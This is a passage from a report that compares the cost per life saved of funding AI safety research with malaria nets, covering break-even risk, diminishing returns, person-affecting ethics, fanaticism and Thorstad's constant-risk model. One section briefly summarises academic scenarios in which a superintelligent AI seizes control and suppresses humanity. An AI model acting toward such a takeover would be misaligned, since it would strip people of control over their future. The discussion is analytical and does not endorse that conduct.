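| AI safety, if the risk is 1% | $1,220 | 0.08 |
| AI safety, if the risk is 10% | $122 | 0.8 |
| Nets, on Greaves and MacAskill's figure | $4,000 | 0.025 |
| Nets, on GiveWell's newest figure | $5,500 | 0.018 |
| Vitamin A, on GiveWell's newest figure | $3,500 | 0.029 |

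AI safety matches nets that save a life for $4,000 when 8.2*p* is 0.025, so the break-even risk is about 0.3%. It falls to 0.22% with GiveWell's newest figure for nets and rises to 0.35% with the figure for vitamin A, so the choice of charity hardly matters. The assumption about how much of the risk the money removes matters far more. If $1 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, rather than 1%, the break-even risk is 3%, and if it removes 0.01%, the break-even risk is 30%.

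In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. This is just above the 0.3% break-even risk on the original assumption, so even they would narrowly favour AI safety. If the money works a tenth as well, the break-even risk rises to 3%, and the AI experts' estimate of 3% only just meets it. The 2026 expert panel gave a 2% chance, by 2050, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In expected deaths, that is equivalent to a 0.2% to 2% chance that everyone dies, depending on how many people the catastrophe kills. That range includes 0.3% but is entirely below 3%.

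There may also be better near-term uses of money than nets. Greaves and MacAskill treat nets as a rough upper limit on what money can do in the near term, but they accept that something more speculative might do better. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes around a million deaths a year to lead poisoning, a problem that until recently received only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists. A donor willing to fund unproven AI research should compare it with unproven near-term work, such as reducing lead poisoning, as well as with nets.

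### Lifland's doubts

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, made a rough comparison like this in 2022. He was responding to Alexander and others who had said that AI safety could be a priority even without counting future people. He found this suspiciously convenient, because it meant that people should do the same work whether or not future people mattered.

For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He took this to mean a relative reduction, supposed that the spending would have to continue for thirty years, and used Ord's 10% for the risk:

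$$\frac{\$3\text{ billion}}{8\text{ billion} \times 0.1 \times 0.01} = \$375 \text{ per life}$$

That is a twelfth of the $4,500 he used for GiveWell's charities. He also estimated that saving a life costs about $1,000 through work on pandemics and $1,250 through work on nuclear war.

Taken literally, these figures favour AI safety even with no weight on future people. Lifland didn't take them literally, because he thought any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. For the pandemic estimate, he relied on a paper that implied a cost of about $104,000 a life, but he cut that by a factor of roughly 100 because the paper's estimates were described as conservative. The AI estimate is also uncertain, since the cost falls from $375 to less than $40 if 80,000 Hours meant a reduction of one percentage point.

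He concluded that the case for putting existential risk well ahead of everything else may require caring about future people. Without them, the case depends, in his view, on debatable claims about how much the work achieves and how much animals matter. He included animals because he thought campaigns for farm animals might do as much good per dollar as saving a human life for about $450. Someone who counts only people can ignore that comparison, but many donors who reject longtermism care about animals.

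Lifland also cited a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk removed, which works out at $125 to $1,250 per life saved. A commenter objected that the fund's willingness to pay this much is no evidence that anyone can deliver the reduction at that price. NunoSempere makes the same distinction in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026, written some years earlier), where he says he would pay $6,000 for a good pair of headphones if he had to, but can buy an excellent pair for less than $500.

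NunoSempere tried to estimate what it has actually cost to reduce existential risk through AI safety work. He guessed that the whole field had reduced the risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that it contained 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. These guesses gave a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point. Saving as many people with nets, at $4,000 a life, would cost about $3.3 billion, so AI safety is cheaper across his whole range.

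His result is less helpful than it looks. The top of his range is nearly 700 times the bottom, and a sceptic would dispute the most important input, which is how much the field has reduced the risk. He deliberately counted only the good the field had done, though he acknowledged that it might have done net harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. He also noted that people from a community concerned about AI risk had been involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures are also for existential risk, which includes outcomes that most people now alive would survive.

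Even teams that study the same grants can disagree a lot. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving reports that its researchers and GiveWell's each assessed a sample of the other's global health grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's researchers rated their own grants, many of them for policy and research, about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's researchers did. Those grants have goals that can be at least partly measured. Nobody can count the deaths that AI safety work prevents, so two careful teams could easily disagree about its cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, which would remove most of Lifland's twelvefold advantage.

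Someone who compares many uncertain projects and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit will also tend to pick one whose benefit has been overestimated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. This affects GiveWell's charities too, but less, because trials limit how wrong their estimates can be.

Alexander replied that ordinary people don't choose causes this way, and that they wouldn't say much about cost-effectiveness if offered a choice between preventing their own deaths and getting chickens bigger cages. He also asked why longtermism should get special attention when a perfect philosopher would have to answer a dozen other awkward questions first. But he added that his own view rested on human extinction being "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland pointed out that Alexander's original post had not said this. The addition is a substantial concession,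 because a case based only on people alive now cannot count that extra badness.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, wrote on Twitter that being "merely 4-20X better" when future people aren't counted didn't seem like a slam dunk. A twentyfold advantage would be decisive between two malaria charities, but it is much less decisive here because the estimates for AI safety are mostly guesses.

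### What the next dollar does

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Lifland that making existential risk the *top* priority probably depends on caring a good deal about future people. He suggested that this might require valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, mainly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk was very cost-effective, but that the world would spend at least tens of billions over the following decades, after which a further donation might do 10 to 100 times less good.

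Todd had earlier calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, even if future generations were given no value. That figure implies a population of about 7.8 billion and a cost of $3,000 per life saved. With 8.2 billion people and a cost of $5,500 per life saved by malaria nets, the limit rises to about $450 billion. Todd thought $234 billion could reduce total existential risk this century from Ord's estimate of 16% to 15%, because less than $300 million a year was then being spent on the most important work.

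He worried about diminishing returns. The first percentage point of risk reduction might cost only $10 billion, which would save about 20 times as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities. The next might cost $100 billion or more, which would save at most about twice as many lives per dollar as those charities. A donor who gives at that stage gets the lower return, however good the early grants were.

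Todd's best guess was that the returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. If *S* is the amount already spent and *k* is a constant, then

$$\text{reduction} = k \ln S, \qquad \text{effect of one more dollar} = \frac{k}{S}$$

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown from under $100 million a year, the figure Shulman and Thornley used, to an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. If the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to annual spending, and $1 billion would have removed 1% of the risk at the old level of spending, the break-even risk has risen from 0.3% to more than 5%.

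That is probably too pessimistic. The formula treats the problem as fixed, but researchers now have far more capable models to study than a few years ago, and companies and governments pay more attention to the research. Lifland doubted that the earliest money had gone to easy wins, because the field had not yet identified its main problems. Todd accepted that the first $100 million, or the first hundred researchers, might even have had slightly increasing returns.

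Charities for the poor face diminishing returns as well. GiveWell gives an imaginary example in which $1 million of nets goes to the places with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but neither amount saves lives at that cost. GiveWell expects its grants to grow from $427 million in 2025 to around $1 billion or more in 2026, which could make each additional life more expensive to save. Still, Coefficient Giving thinks that returns fall more slowly for GiveWell than for its own grants, as one would expect with nets, because many villages are similar.

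Diminishing returns also mean that a donor need not give to only one cause. Suppose a donor counts only present people, puts the risk at 1%, and thinks that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk at today's level of spending. On the table's figures, AI safety is then about 3.3 times as cost-effective as nets at $4,000 per life saved. With logarithmic returns, the donor should want annual spending on AI safety to rise to about $5.9 billion and any further money to go to nets. If the donor instead puts the risk at 0.1%, the same assumptions imply that the world already spends too much on AI safety.

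Some projects lose most of their value when only people alive now count, even if they work perfectly. A refuge that let a few thousand people outlive a catastrophe might save humanity's future, but it would do almost nothing for the billions who died. One commenter on Lifland's post made the same point about biological risks, where measures that prevent a catastrophe can differ a lot from measures that prevent extinction. Work that also reduces the harm from smaller disasters does more for people alive today.

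### People who will be dead by then

For someone who counts only people alive now, preventing a catastrophe in 2090 is worth less than preventing one tomorrow. Many of those people will have died by 2090, and those still alive will be old and have fewer years to lose. The calculations so far don't account for this, as another commenter on Lifland's post pointed out.

A simplified population, in which ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80, shows roughly how large the correction is. A catastrophe in 25 years would kill 69% of the people alive today, and one in 50 years would kill 38%. If the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next hundred years, it would kill 40% of them on average, which raises the break-even risk from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

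Counting years of life makes a bigger difference. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who in this population would have nearly 80 years ahead of them. The average person alive today would lose 40 years in a catastrophe tomorrow, but only about 11 in one at a random time in the next century, because many would have died already. The break-even risk is then about 2.3%, even if the money is as effective as Greaves and MacAskill assume.

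The correction is much smaller for people who expect the danger soon. If all the risk falls within the next 25 years, the break-even risk is about 0.4% counting lives and 0.8% counting years of life. Person-affecting views that also count everyone who will be born whatever we do avoid most of the correction, since the people who replace us would count too.

### Dividing the money

A large funder doesn't have to settle all this before giving anything away. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became Coefficient Giving, would support several causes whose rankings depended on very debatable questions, such as how much chickens matter compared with people. He called a set of views about such questions a worldview, and his reason for diversifying was strong uncertainty about which worldview was right. He rejected the investor's reason,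 which is to make returns less variable, because a foundation that achieves nothing does not face anything like bankruptcy.

By 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", with one share for work that looked best from a "long-termist" perspective and another for work that looked best from a "near-termist" one. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), Karnofsky described a possible bucket that valued preventing an existential catastrophe as much as averting a trillion trillion trillion premature deaths. If Open Philanthropy had measured every grant on the same scale, nearly all the money would have gone to one worldview, because a number that large outweighs the others even if the funder thinks the view behind it is very unlikely to be true. Karnofsky didn't want the whole foundation to depend on "one weird number", and he worried that committing everything to one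 cause would mean missing other opportunities if he later changed his mind.

The buckets protect the funder from a bad number, but it must still judge how large each bucket should be, and people inside the organisation disagree about the principle. Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and expects those recommendations to account for a little over 10% of its giving that year. It did so mainly because the next dollar seemed to do about as much good there as in its other global health work. Alexander Berger saw some further value in "a modicum of worldview diversification". His co-author disagreed, and thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured the benefits.

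Open Philanthropy has changed the labels for its AI work several times. When Karnofsky and Berger divided the management between them, it put AI under "longtermism", separate from "Global Health and Wellbeing". It later renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". In July 2025, the website menu on its grant page *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* listed "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

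The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* criticised this change across effective altruism and guessed that it was almost entirely due to concern about public relations. A simpler possible explanation is that people can support work against catastrophes for many reasons, while a "longtermist" programme sounds as if it is only for longtermists. The post's more important concern is that organisations that adopt the new label as their actual goal may neglect projects that would improve the far future without preventing a catastrophe.

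In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the old name misled people about the work and didn't cover all of it, although the vast majority of the funding still went to reducing catastrophic risk. *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program* adds that some of the work could help humanity reach the best possible outcomes, and that the organisation preferred a shorter name that said what it was for. None of these reasons is a change of mind about whether future people matter. A month later the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join.

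Donors who join the AI fund won't find a cost per life saved to compare with GiveWell's $5,500. Coefficient Giving considers formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less informative when the goal is hard to measure, as with reducing the chance of global catastrophe. For such causes it relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking the available grants. That is a sensible way to choose between two AI safety projects, but a donor who counts only people alive now can't use it to decide whether to buy bed nets instead.

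## Adding future generations to the calculation

In the comparison with mosquito nets, at most 8.2 billion lives were at stake. Also counting people not yet born can make that number far larger, while the risk, the cost and the effect of the money stay the same.

Bostrom begins with a future in which humanity never leaves Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people can live on it at any one time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, then saves a hundred million lives in expectation:

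$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$$

If we count only people alive now, saving that many takes a risk reduction of 1.2 percentage points, which is more than a million times as large.

He also considers a future full of minds running on computers, with room for 10⁵² lives. He writes that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't weaken his argument, but it is a reason to be wary of numbers this big, because readers are unlikely to notice even a huge error when it doesn't change the conclusion.

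### The estimate for AI

Greaves and MacAskill combine the size of the future with their cautious figures for AI, a 0.1% risk of which $1 billion removes 1%. If *N* is the number of lives at stake, each $100 saves

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.01 \times N}{10^7} = 10^{-12} \times N \text{ lives}$$

They try three values of *N*. The smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century. The middle one, 10¹⁸, counts only the lives expected from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. They think any reasonable estimate is at least as high as the largest, 10²⁴, because small chances of an enormous future dominate the average. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number of lives, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies the smallest estimate by about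 a hundred.

These are their results, in lives saved per $100.

| Use of the money | 10¹⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets, and the break-even risk falls from 0.3% to 1 in 4 million. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% should then both rank AI safety above nets. So should the forum commenter who put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 1 in 10 million, if all of that risk comes from AI. At that rate, the risk over a century is about 1 in a million, which is still above the break-even risk.

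The future doesn't have to be nearly this large for AI safety to be a better use of money than mosquito nets. On the same assumptions about the risk and the money, it is enough for 25 billion lives to be at stake. About 8 billion of those people are already alive, and the other 17 billion would be born in less than two centuries at ten billion births a century. If the money is a thousand times less effective, the threshold rises to 25 trillion, which is still only a quarter of the smallest estimate. Longtermists therefore rarely need an enormous number of future lives to favour AI safety over nets. They do need humanity to last for a while after it survives AI, and other dangers could prevent that.

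It still matters whether the money reduces the risk or increases it. With a 1% risk and 10¹⁴ lives at stake, $1 billion has to remove only one part in 4 million of the risk to match spending on bed nets. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so the donor is betting that the work helps at all. If it makes things worse, the harm also grows with the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be overly pessimistic to think safety work at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right for the field as a whole, but a donor still has to judge each project separately, particularly one whose results also make AI more capable.

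They do describe a case in which AI safety is the worse use of money. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves only 0.001 lives. They consider that combination of inputs unreasonable, but admit that others will disagree and that the inputs need much more research.

### Rivals that also help the future

The size of the future can't help a donor choose between AI safety and pandemic prevention, because it multiplies the value of both. In the table, AI safety does 5,000 times as much good in every column. That ratio comes from the assumed risks and costs. The pandemic figure uses a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction and assumes that removing 1% of that risk costs $250 billion. Greaves and MacAskill call that cost very conservative, and the spending would also improve health systems overall, so the true gap could be far smaller. The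 exact probability of AI catastrophe therefore matters to a longtermist making this choice, even if they could set it aside when comparing AI safety with bed nets.

The figure for nets may also be too low, because the table leaves out any effects they have on the distant future. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that these effects could be large. They accept that future lives count fully, but question the assumption that after a disaster short of extinction, the population eventually returns to where it would have been.

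In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, which depend on the amount of capital per worker, not the number of workers. If a nuclear war destroyed half the people and half the capital, the survivors would be as rich on average as people were before. They would have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population would permanently be half as large as it would have been without the war.

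The same reasoning applies to saving lives. A net that saves someone costs about $5,000 per life, and about $40,000 of extra capital would keep the amount per person unchanged. For $45,000, then, the population becomes permanently larger by one part in eight billion. Each $100 buys 0.0022 of such a life, and with 10²⁴ future lives it adds

$$\frac{0.0022 \times 10^{24}}{8 \times 10^9} = 2.75 \times 10^{11} \text{ lives}$$

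AI safety adds less than four times as many. The break-even risk goes back up to about 0.03%, however large the future is, because *N* now multiplies both sides of the comparison. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is well above that, but an estimate of 0.01% is below it.

Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend this scheme. It would be politically awkward, and the calculation requires one economic model of fertility to stay true indefinitely. In a model where natural resources limit the population, it recovers after a disaster and one extra person makes no lasting difference. Extinction is permanent in every model. A donor who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model behind the scheme holds indefinitely should divide the scheme's benefit by ten. AI safety is then well ahead again, but by 36 to 1 rather than the 40 trillion to 1 in the table.

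### Is it a loss if people never exist?

All of these totals count a life that never begins as a loss. Someone with a person-affecting view can deny this, because if humanity dies out early, the people who would have come later never exist to be worse off. On that view, the loss is mainly what happens to people who do exist, and the donor's break-even risk is again about 0.3%.

A simple example challenges the idea that creating a happy person is neutral. A couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If "neutral" means exactly as good as having no child, then the second and third options are each as good as the first, so they must be as good as each other, even though the third is clearly better than the second.

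Defenders can reply that "neutral" means nobody can rank the outcomes with a child against the outcome without one. This avoids the contradiction but creates a problem for policy. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will also change which people are born. Someone who refuses to compare futures containing different people can't say that cutting emissions makes the future better. Greaves and MacAskill consider such strict views implausible for this reason. People who accept wider person-affecting views can compare how well people fare in two futures even if the people are different. They avoid the climate problem and can still hold that adding extra people is no benefit.

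A reader unsure who is right could give a 10% chance to the view that future lives count fully. Multiplying by that chance reduces 10¹⁴ lives to 10¹³ and makes the break-even risk 1 in 400,000. The number of future lives still almost completely determines the answer, a result that Karnofsky's buckets were partly meant to avoid. Whether people should weight moral views by their probabilities in this way is disputed.

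### What an average future life is worth

The totals also assume that future lives will be worth living. Their exact value hardly affects the comparison with nets, since halving it only raises the break-even risk from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 2 million. But if the average future life is worse than nothing, preventing extinction does harm, and a larger future means more harm.

Bostrom is hopeful that moral and technological progress will remove much of the disease, poverty and injustice that spoil lives today. The philosopher David Benatar, by contrast, holds that coming into existence is always a harm. Someone far less pessimistic could still worry about huge numbers of suffering animals or artificial minds. Greaves and MacAskill reply that work on AI would remain valuable even if the future were bad on the whole, because it could improve a civilisation that will exist either way. That is a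 good defence of research on giving AI systems decent goals, but not of a project whose only effect is to make extinction less likely.

A lower value for lives merely because they come later would do much more damage to the argument. Economists call this pure time preference. Take ten billion lives a century, or 100 million a year, and reduce their value by 1% for each year of delay. The whole of an endless future then counts for about

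$$\frac{100\text{ million}}{0.01} = 10\text{ billion lives}$$

Adding the people now alive brings the total to 18.2 billion. The break-even risk is then 0.14%, about half what it was for present people alone.

The usual objection to pure time preference is that it treats people unequally based on when they are born. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally reject it, though in a survey of economists who study discounting, only 38% rejected it. Governments do discount future benefits, but partly for other reasons, such as expecting people to be richer in the future.

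### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the likelier reasons their argument might fail. They ask the reader to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing, and many people think it must at least be permissible to save the thousand.

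Fanaticism is hard to avoid. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of offers that begins with a large and certain benefit. Each offer after that has a very slightly lower chance of success and a vastly bigger benefit. Every trade looks worth making, but someone who makes them all ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of success, however much bigger the benefit. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases.

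*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies to them by proposing a cut-off for the change in probability at each trade, so that a small enough drop is ignored. But many negligible drops can add up to nearly all of the probability.

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) examines the simplest response to cases such as Pascal's Mugging, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for money and promises to use magic to provide an astronomically large benefit in return. The victim can't be certain that the stranger is lying, so if the promised benefit is large enough, expected value favours handing over the money. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that people who ignore very small probabilities should still be longtermists.

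Whether that is true of AI safety depends on which probability is supposed to be tiny. On most estimates, the risk of catastrophe is not. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people take precautions against much smaller risks. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet is not considered fanatical. At the same rate, an individual who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that intuitions are less clear in that case.

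This problem also arises without longtermism. The $10,000 donation has the same one-in-ten-billion chance of success if the donor wants to save only the people now alive, so a rule of ignoring chances below one in a billion would exclude it either way. The rule would also have strange results for groups. If 100,000 donors followed it, they would withhold $1 billion that could have given them a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

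Longtermists face the extra problem of relying on tiny probabilities only when they use the larger estimates of the future population. A one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the Milky Way is enough to produce 10²⁴ expected lives. Someone who distrusts such small probabilities can exclude space settlement and use an estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, which is more than AI safety needs to outperform bed nets.

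### How much longtermism a donor has to accept

Greaves and Tarsney describe two forms of longtermism. A minimal longtermist thinks philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should put significantly more into reducing existential risks from technology, for the sake of the far future. That might take less than 2% of world output. An expansive longtermist thinks there are many other ways to improve the far future, that the far future is the main consideration in nearly all decisions, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world output already went to improving it.

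The expansive view could apply even to the choice of breakfast. Someone who eats an expensive breakfast saves less, which slightly lowers economic growth, and growth may affect the course of civilisation for better or worse. With enough future lives at stake, that tiny effect could matter more than how the food tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find this kind of argument suggestive but inconclusive. It isn't clear whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk. Minimal longtermism doesn't depend on this kind of argument, and neither does a donor's choice between AI safety and bed nets.

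The amount of money is harder to keep minimal. In an illustrative model, they assume that the world spends 0.001% of its output on existential risk, and that both this spending and ordinary consumption have logarithmic returns. Suppose the next dollar spent on existential risk does *k* times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty. Their working then comes to

$$\text{best share of world output} = \frac{k}{k + 4{,}000}$$

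The best share is about 0.25% if *k* is 10 and 71% if *k* is 10,000. On the smallest estimate of the future, AI safety did 4,000 times as much good as nets. If nets did only as much good as cash for the very poor, the formula would imply spending half of world output. This shows that even a cautious estimate of future lives can lead to a radical conclusion, but the 50% isn't a serious budget proposal, because nobody has evidence that returns stay logarithmic over such a range.

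Greaves and Tarsney imagine that this might involve most people working on existential safety and eating rice and beans, with little spending on healthcare or the arts. They think such a society is less likely to be best than one that reduces risk largely through good government, education and prosperity, partly because people would burn out or rebel. They also distinguish what would be best from what people must do. Someone who finds the sacrifice too demanding can deny that we must always do what is best and still value the future just as much. This is a fair answer to Shulman and Thornley's complaint that longtermism demands too much, although a government would still need a principle for deciding where to stop.

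Their distinction also affects the choice of name. They point out that if reducing risks from technology is the only effective way to help the far future, saying that those risks matter most would be just as true and more informative.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

So far "lives saved" has meant preventing extinction, but Greaves and MacAskill's argument about AI mainly concerns who controls the future. In one of their scenarios, a superintelligent AI takes over and suppresses or eliminates humanity to pursue its own goals. In the other, an authoritarian country builds such an AI first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, an AI army removes the danger of a coup, and before dying the leader hands power to an AI that shares his aims. An AI ruler doesn't age and can copy itself, so its rule could last as long as civilisation.

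They expect these futures to contain enormous populations, because a ruler with almost any large ambition would want more resources and a workforce to use them. Some of those workers might be conscious AI systems whose welfare matters. Work to improve these futures would then benefit lives that will exist in any case, so the argument for it doesn't depend on the claim that creating extra people is a benefit. People who hold wide person-affecting views can therefore support it, and so can people who are pessimistic about the average future life. The argument still depends on caring about people in the far future.

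People alive now would also lose from such a takeover, but less than from extinction. If a permanent dictatorship took away a quarter of the value of everyone's remaining life, preventing it would be worth a quarter as much to them as preventing extinction, and the break-even risk would be about 1.2% instead of 0.3%. They would lose just as much if the regime fell the day after the last of them died, so its permanence, which makes the outcome existential, matters only to someone who cares about later generations.

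The definition of existential risk therefore causes a problem for anyone who wants to reject longtermism but keep the concept of existential risk. Existential catastrophes other than extinction count as catastrophes because humanity loses its long-term potential. If civilisation settled permanently at about today's level of technology, people now alive might hardly notice, yet Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe. He also describes machines without consciousness replacing us and building a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy. If that happened gradually, after everyone now alive had died, it would not harm present people.

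This argument is right about the concept, but much of the practical work protects both present and future people. Keeping an AI system from seizing power does so, as does keeping a general from using AI to stage a coup. Someone who cares about their grandchildren has a further reason to support this work, even if they have no view about the next million years. By contrast, the value of research on how a distant civilisation should divide up the galaxy lies almost entirely in the future.

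### Other reasons to mind extinction

Extinction may also be worse than the deaths it involves for reasons that don't require adding up future lives. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The important difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

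In *The Precipice*, Ord gives five reasons to care about existential risk, listed in the reference article *ethics of existential risk* as the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. This report has already discussed the first two. The appeal to the past is that earlier generations handed down languages, knowledge and unfinished projects, and we would be the ones who let them end. The appeal to virtue treats humanity somewhat like a person, who would be reckless to gamble everything for a short-term gain. The appeal to cosmic significance is that, if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, our extinction would remove the only beings able to understand it.

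Bostrom adds similar grounds, quoting the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. He also notes that many people alive now strongly want humanity to continue, and that after proper discussion a majority would plausibly support reducing the risk, even if hypothetical future people had no say. That last reason fits quite well with a case based on present people, since it appeals only to what they want.

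These grounds add less weight to extinction than the longtermist totals do, but they can still change the answer. If someone thinks the end of humanity is ten times as bad as the deaths alone, the break-even risk falls from 0.3% to 0.03%. Alexander could defend his view that extinction is "extra bad" on Ord's broader grounds, without counting future lives. But these grounds don't determine how much worse extinction is, so each person has to choose the multiplier. One way is to ask how many deaths in smaller disasters, spread over many centuries, would be as bad as the end of humanity. Someone who answers 80 billion has a multiplier of about ten.

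## Asking how long the benefit of survival lasts

The smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's totals, 10¹⁴ future lives, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years after surviving AI. If something else is likely to kill everyone much sooner, preventing an AI catastrophe saves far fewer lives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this point to argue that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason than optimists to treat reducing it as overwhelmingly important.

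Thorstad grants that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value, so a longtermist can't answer him by defending those assumptions. He also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, which keeps the mathematics simple.

### The same risk in every century

Suppose that each century of human life has the value *v*, and that humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it gains this century's *v*. It then has a chance of 1 − *r* of gaining the next century's *v* as well, a chance of (1 − *r*)² of gaining the one after that, and so on. Surviving this century is therefore worth

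$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

That is five centuries of human life if the risk is 20%, and a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that some spending removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of extinction this century falls by *f* × *r*, so the benefit is

$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same relative cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the survivors can expect a shorter future. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

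If the spending instead lowers the risk by a fixed absolute amount *a*, the benefit is *av*/*r*, which falls as the risk rises. Cutting a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundredth as much as cutting a 0.2% risk by the same amount.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI are a 0.1% risk and a 1% relative reduction in that risk for $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the absolute risk by 10⁻¹². With ten billion lives in each century, each $100 saves 0.01/*r* lives. The figures in this table were calculated for this report from Thorstad's formula and are not published estimates.

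| Total existential risk per century | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with nets at $4,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 2 times as many |
| 1% | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 10 | 400 times |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4,000 times |

The last row matches the result for 10¹⁴ lives, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century gives humanity an expected future of about a million years. Anyone who uses that total in effect assumes that later centuries will be about that safe. If the risk stays at 20%, AI safety still does twice as much good as nets, but estimates of what the money achieves could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

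The 20% row combines a very high total risk with a very low risk from AI, so AI accounts for only 0.5% of the total. Many pessimists think AI accounts for most of it. Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, or 60% of the total. If both figures stayed the same in every century, removing 1% of the AI risk would remove 0.6% of the total. By Thorstad's formula, that is worth 60 million lives, or 6 lives for each $100, which is 240 times as many as nets would save. In this model, then, AI safety loses most of its value when the risks from other sources are high.

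A longtermist who accepts this model must still accept a much smaller benefit from reducing risk. With a 10% AI risk and 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the same $100 would save 10,000 lives instead of 6. If the total risk is one in six, surviving this century is worth only 60 billion lives. Counting future generations then makes the benefit about seven times what it is for people alive today, compared with more than 10,000 times on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest total. Thorstad says that his argument does little to challenge any work that is cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

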